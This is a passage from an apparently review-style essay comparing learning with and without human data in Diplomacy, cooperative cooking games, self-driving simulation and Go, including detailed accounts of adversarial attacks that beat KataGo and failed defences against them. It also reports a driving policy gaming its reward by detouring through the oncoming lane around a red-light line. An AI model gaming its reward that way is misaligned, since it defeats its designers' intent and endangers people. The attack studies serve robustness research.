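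| Single player | Six copies of | Single player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play with a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play with a human start | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did badly among copies of SearchBot, but SearchBot also did badly among six copies of DORA, which it should not have if DORA were simply weak. Even two versions of DORA that differed only in their random starting weights couldn't work together. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play had found different equilibria, some very far from human play.

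Training first on human games helped a great deal in Diplomacy, but later training can erode the benefit. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a program called DipNet on more than 150,000 human games and then continued with self-play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, report that the self-play led to a breakdown in cooperation.

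### Search that stays close to human play

Jacob and colleagues' solution was to make the program's search take human habits into account on every turn. The search looks for an equilibrium in which each player maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ Σ π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)]

Here u(π) is the player's expected score given what the others do, and τ is a policy cloned from human games. The sum is a KL penalty. Unlike AlphaStar's, it applies while the program chooses its moves, and it is meant to help the program predict and fit in with people. Because the penalty applies to every player, the search also models the others as playing somewhat like humans.

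The weight λ controls how much expected score a player gives up to stay close to human play. At λ = 0, human play has no influence on the search. As λ grows, the policy approaches the clone. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy has the same form as under the language-model penalty described earlier, with λ in place of β.

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time. If the moves are equally good, the best policy keeps these proportions for any positive λ. If B is worth 0.1 more, the policy plays B 23% of the time when λ is 0.1 and almost always when λ is 0.001. A small penalty can therefore make the policy follow human habits when moves are equally good and still let it choose a clearly better move. This suits conventions well, since they involve choosing between equally good options.

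Jacob and colleagues tested how well different programs predicted the orders in 226 human games. DORA's most likely order matched the person's only 29.1% of the time. With λ at 0.1, the penalised search predicted people as accurately as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much against six clones. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than a search with no penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better, so some attention to human habits made the program stronger.

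The penalty also improved predictions in chess, a purely competitive game. The best clone of players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves, and adding a search penalized for straying from the clone raised this to 54.3%. A model of strong players should probably look ahead, because they do.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built the penalty into self-play training as well. Its agent, Diplodocus, assumes that other players vary in how closely they follow the clone, so it draws their λ from a range of values. For its own moves it uses a λ of only 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it stays closer to human openings.

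Apart from the penalised search, training was largely the same as DORA's. Several programs with the same network design played in a mixed pool of agents, so different uses of human games can be compared.

| Use of human games | Average score in the pool |
|---|---|
| None (DORA) | 13% |
| Starting networks only | 15% |
| Starting networks, with the human policy also suggesting moves throughout training | 20% |
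| Penalty during training and play (two versions of Diplodocus) | 28% and 29% |

As with AlphaStar, using human data throughout training helped much more than using it only at the start.

In the test with people, one program played with six of the 62 human participants in each of 200 games. The players knew that a program was taking part but not which player it was. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, the best scores of anyone who played more than two games. DORA averaged 13%, about what an average player would get, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

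The margins of error were about 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people. A simpler agent, trained only to respond well to the human clone, averaged 23%, which is also too close to Diplodocus's score to show a real difference. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer.

Bakhtin and colleagues argue that in games involving cooperation, self-play alone can't guarantee good results with people, even with unlimited computation. This supports the claim that human expertise leads to better final solutions more strongly than most evidence from single-player tasks does, because in those tasks a learner without human data might catch up with more practice. The argument depends on cooperation rather than the number of players. Self-play produced a superhuman program for six-player poker, where players have little reason to help each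 other.

### Have varied partners closed the gap?

Self-taught agents have closed much of the gap in Overcooked, but the game may be an easy test. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that agents fail with new partners in Overcooked largely because they reach situations they never saw in training. This supports the alternative explanation for Carroll and colleagues' results, that training with a model that imitates human play helps mainly by showing the agent more situations. Gessler and colleagues designed a new version of the game in which seeing every situation isn't enough. Some of its tasks require partners to agree on a signal while they play.

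If unfamiliar situations are the main problem, varying the kitchens might work as well as varying the partners. Carroll and colleagues had suggested this. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained a single self-play agent on kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. When paired with people, the agent achieved a higher cooperation score than agents trained with a population of partners, and participants rated it above the best earlier methods. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines the two approaches by varying the environment both while the population of partners is learning and while the new agent trains with them.

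But variety in training doesn't guarantee that an agent will adapt. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with partners who did only part of the job. When the partner served soup but never fetched onions, the self-play agent fetched none either, so the team produced nothing. An agent trained with PopGen's more varied partners put about five onions in the pot per game. Fictitious Co-Play agents also concentrated on serving and did little when the partner was already doing it.

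Other researchers build agents that try to identify their partner's strategy during the game. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an agent that kept its first estimate of the strategy lost reward when its partner changed halfway through, which shows the value of updating. But in the kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone, a simpler agent trained with a varied population did better than the agent that modelled its partner.

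These newer studies mostly use Overcooked, so they don't show whether varied partners could replace human data in a game with as many conventions as Diplomacy. Also, much of the evidence comes from simulated partners. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out that researchers rarely test whether the agents that do best with simulated partners also do best with people, and describes plans for a study with 100 participants to test this.

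## What has driving shown about learning with and without human data?

Like some games, driving depends on cooperating with strangers. Companies have recorded huge amounts of human driving that a learner can imitate. Errors can kill people, so a learner can't practise on public roads as AlphaGo Zero practised Go. Researchers have therefore trained driving policies both from recordings and by self-play, mostly in simulators.

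Most driving is uneventful, so a policy trained purely by imitation gets many examples of following a lane and very few of dangers such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. Its compounding errors also do the most damage in these rare situations. In addition, imitation training has no separate penalty for a crash. It treats driving 40 centimetres to one side of a person's path much the same on a wide road, where the error is harmless, as on a narrow one, where it may cause a collision.

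### Adding a reward to imitation

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, added a penalty for getting too close to things. The team, mostly from the self-driving company Waymo, had over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. Their policy maximises

E[total reward] + λ E[log π(a | s)]

The second term is the cloning objective, averaged over the recordings, and λ is its weight. The reward has one part for other vehicles and one for the edge of the road. The first part is min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, so it is zero at a metre or more and −0.6 at 40 centimetres. The recordings guide the policy in common situations, and the reward provides most of the guidance in rare ones.

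To find the rare situations, the team trained a model to predict which segments would lead to a collision or near miss if Waymo's planning software drove them again in simulation. They then trained four methods on the hardest 10% of segments and tested them on segments of different predicted difficulty. The failure rates below are the shares of segments in which the car hit something or left the road.

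| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver (all segments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

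Closed-loop imitation lets the policy drive in the simulator during training and rewards it when its drives resemble human ones. On the hardest 1% of segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation. Over all segments, though, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the combined method and covered more distance.

The choice of recordings mattered about as much as the reward. A model trained to imitate all the recordings failed in 9.7% of the hardest segments. Training it on only the hardest tenth, still without a reward, cut its failures by 41%.

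The poor result for reinforcement learning alone is weak evidence against learning without human data, because the reward gave that learner no incentive to make progress. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress to the combined method, it drove much farther with little loss of safety.

The other road users in these tests repeated their recorded movements whatever the policy did. If the policy slowed down where the recorded human driver hadn't, the car behind could drive into it. The team examined 40 failures of each of the two best methods, and this kind of mismatch caused 15 of the combined method's and 6 of closed-loop imitation's. Some of the measured failures would probably not have happened if the other drivers could have braked.

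### Adding human data to self-play

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, added a little imitation to self-play. One policy controlled every vehicle in a scene, and each vehicle earned 1 point for reaching its destination. They trained a second policy to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving, and applied a small KL penalty during self-play to keep the first policy close to this one, much as the Diplomacy researchers had done.

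They tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes, first among copies of themselves and then among replayed human drivers.

| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions with replayed drivers | Destination reached among replayed drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44% |
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76% |

As in Overcooked and Diplomacy, policies trained by self-play alone did decently with copies of themselves but much worse with people. Adding the penalty nearly halved collisions with replayed human drivers. The study's headline collision rate of 3% is for copies driving together in the training scenes, so it doesn't measure how well the policy copes with people.

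The comparison of collision rates is biased in the clone's favour, because a vehicle that left the road disappeared from the scene and could no longer hit anyone. The clone seems to collide no more often than the penalised policy, but it left the road 19% of the time, compared with 9% for the penalised policy.

The penalty also made the driving more human-like. In the training scenes, it reduced the average distance between the policy's position and the recorded driver's by about 60%, and the average difference in speed by about 64%. The success rate at reaching destinations hardly changed. The policy did not copy many of the clone's mistakes, which suggests that the human data can be imperfect as long as the reward corrects it.

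These agents were still improving when training stopped, and they had practised on only 200 scenes. With far more practice, self-play might not have needed human data.

### 1.6 billion kilometres without human driving data

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested that possibility at large scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They built a simulator called Gigaflow that ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One policy controlled all the road users and learned from all their experience. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under 10 days on a single machine with eight GPUs. They estimated the cost at less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 for the full run.

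The team trained the policy without any human driving data, then tested it on three established benchmarks without further training. The scores below are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Roads and situations | How the other cars drive | Best earlier score | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | Invented | By rules, with some scripted hazards | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | From recordings in four cities | By rules, along the middle of the lane | 92.2 | 93.8 |
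| Waymax | From Waymo's recordings | Along recorded paths, with rules setting the speed | 94.3 at most | 99.2 |

Gigaflow's self-play results are the strongest evidence that human driving data may be unnecessary. On Waymax, Gigaflow collided in 0.43% of scenarios, compared with 4.6% for the best earlier entry, which was trained to imitate the human driving in Waymo's recordings. Gigaflow also beat the best earlier entry on CARLA, an expert driver with hand-designed rules.

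The margins are less impressive on nuPlan, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised the combined Waymax score themselves because the benchmark has none. In both benchmarks drawn from real traffic, rules controlled how the other cars sped up and slowed down, although the researchers describe the tests as taking place "amidst human drivers". The policy was therefore tested with real road layouts and realistic starting positions, but not with the full variety of human reactions.

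The amount of practice was crucial. In one test, a blockage forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After about 3 million kilometres of training, cars in the farthest lane merged only some of the time. After 90 million, every car merged reliably. Anyone who had stopped at 3 million kilometres might have concluded that self-play couldn't learn this without human examples.

### What people still designed

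Gigaflow used no human demonstrations, but it contained a lot of human knowledge about driving. People supplied eight maps with 136 kilometres of road, and the software stretched and mirrored the maps to make 128 versions. People also wrote the equations for how vehicles move.

The reward has nine parts, which cover reaching destinations, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, position in the lane, forward movement, reversing, red lights and time. The team chose a range of weights for most of these and drew new values for each simulated driver. The weight on collisions varied from 0 to 3. This produced both reckless and cautious drivers, and the policy had to cope with all of them because it couldn't see other drivers' settings. Up to 5% of drivers also sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason.

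The designers also limited red lights to 10 seconds during training, because a learner that values early rewards more than late ones may run a red light if the wait is long enough. The trained policy still waited at longer lights.

Human designers also determined which side of the road the policy drove on, which self-play otherwise settles by chance. The policy's inputs included the direction of each nearby lane, taken from the map, and facing the wrong way reduced its reward. This is presumably why the same policy could drive in both Singapore, where people keep left, and the United States, where they keep right.

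Other developers have had trouble getting similar results. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, using a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to use their policy on a real car. Their two policies scored between 17 and 30 on the CARLA tests, where Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99. This wasn't a strict replication, because their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, trained for at most 630 simulated years, and had never seen CARLA's maps, which Gigaflow had trained on.

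Many of the failures came from the rules and rewards. The simulator marked each red light with a line across the incoming lane and penalised cars for crossing it. Some cars learned to go around the line by driving through the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the others happened because CARLA and their simulator differed on when a car has entered a junction.

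Their policies also got no reward for stopping at stop signs, and generally stopped only when another vehicle was coming. In 14% of the stop-sign violations they reviewed, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. But the better of the two policies hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did. A low benchmark score can reflect broken rules and missed turns more than crashes, so a combined score by itself is a poor measure of safety.

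### Half an hour of recordings in place of a detailed reward

A reward with nine parts takes a lot of work to get right. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested whether a small set of recordings could serve the same purpose. The policy gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. A KL penalty again kept the policy close to a clone. A faster simulator allowed 20 billion steps of practice, or about 63 years of driving, compared with only 140 million steps in the 2024 study.

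They tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes with replayed human drivers. A collision counts as at-fault if the policy caused it.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
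| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of recordings of human driving cut at-fault collisions to a third, and 60 times as much data did not reduce them further. The crashes were also less severe. With human data, 2% of at-fault collisions involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% without it. The risk of serious injury rises substantially above that threshold.

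However, the policy also left the road more than twice as often as plain self-play did, which partly offsets these gains. At-fault collisions and road departures together total about 2.7% for self-play alone and 2.1% with 30 minutes of human data, a much smaller improvement.

Much of the benefit may come from slowing down. The self-taught policy finished its trips in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for the penalised one, because ordinary reinforcement learning favours reaching the reward as soon as possible. Gigaflow dealt with this partly by penalising harsh acceleration. The self-play baseline here had no such penalties, so the experiment shows that a little human data can replace some of the work of reward design, but not that it would improve Gigaflow.

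A larger model of human driving can also serve as the reference. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) trained simulated traffic for testing self-driving cars. They rewarded their policy for actions to which a model trained on Waymo's recordings assigned high probability, and also applied a KL penalty. The policy scored 0.741 on a Waymo measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play. The reference model scored 0.766, but the new policy ran about ten times as fast.

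Gigaflow scored 0.62 on the 2023 version of this measure, whose scores aren't comparable with those figures. On that version, the best imitation method scored 0.66, recordings of people driving 0.72, and vehicles that never moved 0.50. Gigaflow was therefore less human-like than the best imitation method, but more human-like than one might expect from a policy that had never seen a person drive.

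Developers disagree about whether a human reference is worth having. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a self-play system without demonstrations, argues that imitation penalties stop a policy from exploring freely beyond the recorded driving. *SHRED* (2026) also uses no demonstrations, and it gives pedestrians and cyclists their own ways of moving, whereas Gigaflow's move like small cars. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) takes a more limited approach, using self-play on a map of a new city to adapt a policy without recordings from that city.

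### Benchmark safety and road safety

In a test where every car was driven by a copy of the same policy, Gigaflow averaged 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. The cars were set to drive cautiously and made decisions at more than four times the rate used in training. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but they have to deal with drunk, distracted and impatient strangers. This is evidence that the policy is very reliable among its own copies, which is where self-taught agents have always looked best.

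The benchmarks with recorded traffic are more relevant but cover too little driving. Waymax has 44,097 scenarios, each shorter than 100 metres, so the test covers less than 4,410 kilometres in total. Even at the highest human crash rate that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite, one per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco, a person would probably finish it without a crash. A test this small can expose a bad driver but can't show that a policy is as safe as a person.

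The measurements also contain errors larger than the differences that matter. When Waymax replays what the human drivers did, it registers a collision in 0.61% of scenarios. Taken literally, that would be a crash every 22 minutes. Gigaflow's rate is lower, at 0.43%, but that is not evidence that it drives more safely than those people. Its developers reviewed all 187 collisions and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In many of the others, the car was already overlapping something, usually a pedestrian, when the scenario began.

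All these results also depend on information that a real car lacks. Gigaflow receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, while a real car has to work them out from cameras and other sensors. *Pictura* (Yin et al., 2026) and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) narrow this gap by training policies on simplified camera-like images. Differences in vehicle handling are another problem. Sisask and colleagues found that their policies made no real progress even in a different simulator until training varied how strongly cars responded to steering and acceleration.

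Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and that they can't make claims about the physical world without methods for transferring the policy to real cars. They suggest that combining self-play with recorded driving could help with that transfer.

At least one company, PlusAI, says it already combines human data with self-play. According to its article *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its software for self-driving trucks draws on more than 7 million miles of expert human driving and on simulated traffic trained by self-play. A separate safety layer checks each planned path for collisions before the truck follows it. PlusAI describes the system's safety as "now moving beyond human capability", but the article is marketing and gives no road results.

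If crashes happen independently, a policy would have to drive about 2.5 million kilometres on real roads without a police-reported crash before its developers could be 95% confident that it crashes no more often than American drivers do on average. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would need about four months to cover that distance, which Gigaflow simulates in about 20 minutes.

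## Do self-taught champions have weaknesses that human knowledge would remove?

Gigaflow's safety record among its own copies is weak evidence about situations that the copies never create. Any agent trained by self-play has the same problem, because it learns about the positions its own play leads to, and as it improves it stops making the odd moves that would lead elsewhere. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) points out that another player can take the agent outside this range with legal moves, either on purpose or by playing badly.

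An agent can therefore win almost all its games and still lose badly to one particular opponent. Exploitability measures how badly. With u(π, σ) again standing for the average result of policy π against an opponent's policy σ, and v for the best result a player can guarantee, the exploitability of π is

v − min over σ of u(π, σ)

Suppose a program plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. An opponent who always plays paper gains 0.1 points per game on average, and since v is 0, the program's exploitability is 0.1. The program breaks even against opponents who choose at random, so its average results against them would not reveal the problem.

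Researchers have calculated exploitability exactly for a simple form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, but Go has around 10¹⁷⁰, too many for an exact calculation. For Go, they keep the program fixed and train an attacker against it by reinforcement learning. A successful attack proves a minimum level of exploitability, but the program may still be exploitable if the attack fails, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

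There were good reasons to expect the best Go programs to resist such attacks. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. Any weakness that is easy to find should come up when a program plays copies of itself, and disappear with training.

### An attacker trained against AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues attacked a reproduction of AlphaZero, which is almost purely self-taught. Like AlphaZero, their attacker used tree search, but it predicted its opponent's replies with AlphaZero's own network. The attacker trained first against AlphaZero limited to one simulation per move, then 10, then 50, and so on up to 800.

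*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that the attacker won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations. The victim's strength is less clear. The paper's estimates range from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly superhuman, depending on which earlier results were used for comparison.

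Timbers and colleagues also compared the standard AlphaZero with a version that learned to judge positions differently. The altered version won about 77% of the games between the two. They then trained an attacker against each version, without the gradual increase in difficulty. The attacker won about 40% of its games against the altered version but 20% against the standard one, so a developer who chose the version that won their head-to-head games would have picked the more exploitable program.

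### How a weak player beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, a Go program known to be strong. Their attacker started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side of the games. It could run KataGo's network on any position, which let its search predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's weights. Because a beginner would lose every game to the full program, the attacker first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever it was winning more than half its games.

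The first successful attack took 20 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the attack won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed when it was about to lose under the scoring rules it had trained with, even though its network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. The attack stopped working when KataGo searched as few as 32 positions per move.

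Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it had no useful moves left. The first attacker lost all 1,000 of its games against this version. But the rule created a new weakness, because in some positions whoever moves first loses stones, so passing is the right choice. Another attacker learned to set up such positions.

A longer attack against the version of KataGo with the passing rule exposed a more serious weakness. The attack took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it also worked against ordinary KataGo.

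| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move is already much stronger than the best human players. Running ten million simulations takes a high-end home computer over an hour per move. The attacker used only 600 simulations per move.

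In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. The attacker first places a few stones that look dead and lets KataGo surround them with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the group with a simple move, but its network typically estimates a 99% chance of winning until very late, often until one move before the capture.

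David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that information travels round the ring inside the network, and that the network can't detect when that information has returned to its starting point. If so, the network might count three remaining liberties several times and rate the group as safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. When they changed a single stone to break the ring, many versions of KataGo evaluated the position completely differently, even though the change made almost no difference to the game.

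More search makes the mistake less likely but doesn't reliably prevent it. Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost using a million simulations per move and went back to the last point in each where it could still have won. Even with a billion simulations, it chose a losing move in all five.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. It might have done slightly better with an accurate model of its human opponents, since its search modeled them as replying like KataGo.

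People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo program on the same server, without computer help. Pelrine won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone head start when beating KataGo two games to one in July 2026. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), describes the deciding game as a steady contest for territory with no fierce fighting, which does not sound like the ring attack.

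The comparison with people is a little unfair. Nobody can stop a human champion from learning and then play a million games against them in search of a weakness, and a champion who lost to this trick once would watch for it next time. The weakness is still surprising, because a person who had played Go for only a few months might have seen the danger.

### Defences and the attacks that got past them

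In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. Wu spent hours adding examples by hand, including pairs in which the same group had different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original attacker won 6% of games against KataGo's network without search and none of 400 games when KataGo searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated program, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations.

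*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after another year of training, along with two new ones. In the first, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other's latest version for nine rounds. The second was a new Go program built with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, in case the convolutional network was causing the mistake.

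| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
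| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defended programs handled the attacks they had trained against but not new versions of them. Most of the new attacks still used a ring but changed its size, its position or the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against all the versions in much the same way. KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning that rings in general can run out of liberties.

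The defences still had some value. After the nine rounds, a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defended program's compute did well when the program used 512 simulations but almost always lost when it used 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, if researchers can find attacks with less compute.

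*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one way to reduce the computation needed to find these weaknesses. Its method, MADRID, searches for situations in which a program plays badly, without training an attacker. It uses quality-diversity search, a type of evolutionary method that collects many different solutions instead of a single best one. MADRID also works with any kind of program, whereas the attacks on AlphaZero and KataGo relied on computationally intensive tree search.

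The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer only on self-play games, and it reached roughly the level of the best human players. The original attacker, which had never played against it, still won 2.5% of games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way gives an agent little reason to explore. They also say the cause could be deep learning more generally, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

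### Would human games have helped?

Learning from human games might not have taught KataGo to see that the ring is in danger. People see it easily because they understand how capture works and can apply that understanding to a shape they have never met. A game record contains only the moves, so a network that copies them could predict human play well without learning to count liberties around a ring.

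Human games also contain few examples of large rings, which are very rare in normal play. KataGo's developers chose their examples specifically to teach the program about these rings, and used them in 0.08% of games, or 800 in every million. If that did not remove the weakness, an ordinary collection of human games, with presumably far fewer rings, seems unlikely to.

Human games could help less directly. People play a wider range of positions than a strong program does, including many that follow from mistakes, and this variety might stop a network from relying on a shortcut that fails on rings. Human caution might also help. An early, much weaker version of KataGo resisted one form of the attack better than the strongest version did. The team's Go expert thinks the weaker version did better because it made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and some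 of them happened to save the threatened group. A program that copied cautious players might gain similar protection even if it could not detect the threat, though it would probably win fewer points in ordinary positions.

The attack also works against other programs, but those results don't show whether human games would have protected them. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, even though it plays at a beginner's level. People using the ring trick have also beaten both programs, as well as Sai and Tencent's FineArt. But Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Sai all learned by self-play, so they provide no comparison with programs trained on human games. FineArt might be more informative, but Tencent has not released its code, and Tseng and colleagues say only that it probably follows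 the same design as the others.

Tseng and colleagues also mention a part-convolutional, part-transformer network from research that used recorded games by people and programs. It did better than a similar convolutional network on a set of ring positions but still had the weakness. This is some evidence that human games are not a complete cure. The comparison doesn't show whether they helped, because it was between two kinds of network, not two kinds of training data.

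AlphaGo did start from human games, but it still misjudged its position in the one game it lost to Lee Sedol. It answered Lee's unexpected move 78 with a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said during the match that AlphaGo's value network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and that the estimate didn't collapse until around move 87. Starting from human games evidently doesn't prevent this kind of error. But the value network had learned from self-play games, so the loss isn't a clean test of whether human data helps. AlphaGo's mistake also came in reply to a brilliant move, so it differs from losing to the ring attack, which a beginner can avoid.

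### Fixing weaknesses one at a time

There is better evidence about human knowledge that programmers write into a system by hand. Go programs often misread ladders and occasionally miss that a group is about to be captured, and KataGo's hand-made input features help with both. Its developers also trained it on many variations of some very complicated openings. Wang and colleagues report that other programs still play some of those openings badly.

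Each of these changes helped with a problem that people already knew about. Nobody had written a fix for rings because, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, even though professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019. The researchers learned of it only after their attacker found it.

Supplying the right information doesn't guarantee that a network will use it well. KataGo's network had liberty counts among its inputs and still rated rings with few liberties as safe. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks these forbidden moves.

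So far, human knowledge has been most useful after an attacker has exposed a particular weakness. Wu could then see what the losing positions had in common, which would have been difficult for the program, and write new examples. This contribution differs from starting with human games in the hope that they prevent weaknesses nobody has noticed.

None of these studies includes a controlled test of whether human games make a program harder to exploit. That would require training two otherwise identical programs, one from random play and one from human games followed by self-play, and comparing how much compute new attackers needed to win, say, half their games against each. It would also require a third program that started from equally varied games played by weak or unusual programs. If the third program resisted attacks as well as the one that started from human games, any benefit would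 come from variety, which programs could also supply.

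## Does staying close to human behaviour make a system safer?

The ring attack only makes a Go program lose a game, but a similar failure in medicine or driving could injure someone. It therefore matters whether building on human expertise makes a system safer, as the textbook suggests.

"Safe" can mean that a system does little harm while it learns, that it does nothing unexpected once people use it, or that people can check its decisions and accept them. A system can have one of these properties without the others. A treatment policy trained entirely on old hospital records harms nobody during training, but it may recommend a dangerous drug once doctors start using it. Another policy might choose well every time and still be too complicated for any doctor to check.

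### Accidents during training

AlphaGo Zero played badly in its early games, which harmed no one. A learner that chose medical treatments by trial and error would be experimenting on patients. Even if it picked at random only 1% of the time, it would make about 1,000 random choices in every 100,000 treatments. Randomised trials also assign treatments by chance, but only among options that doctors already consider acceptable. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, give the simpler example of a self-driving car that learns by trial and error and has to hit a post before it can learn to avoid one.

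A clone of a careful expert would be much safer at the start than a random policy. But it may do something dangerous wherever it deviates from the expert, and further reinforcement learning may add dangerous behaviour that the expert never showed. For these reasons, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue in *Trial without Error* that imitation isn't enough, and they had a person watch the learner and step in.

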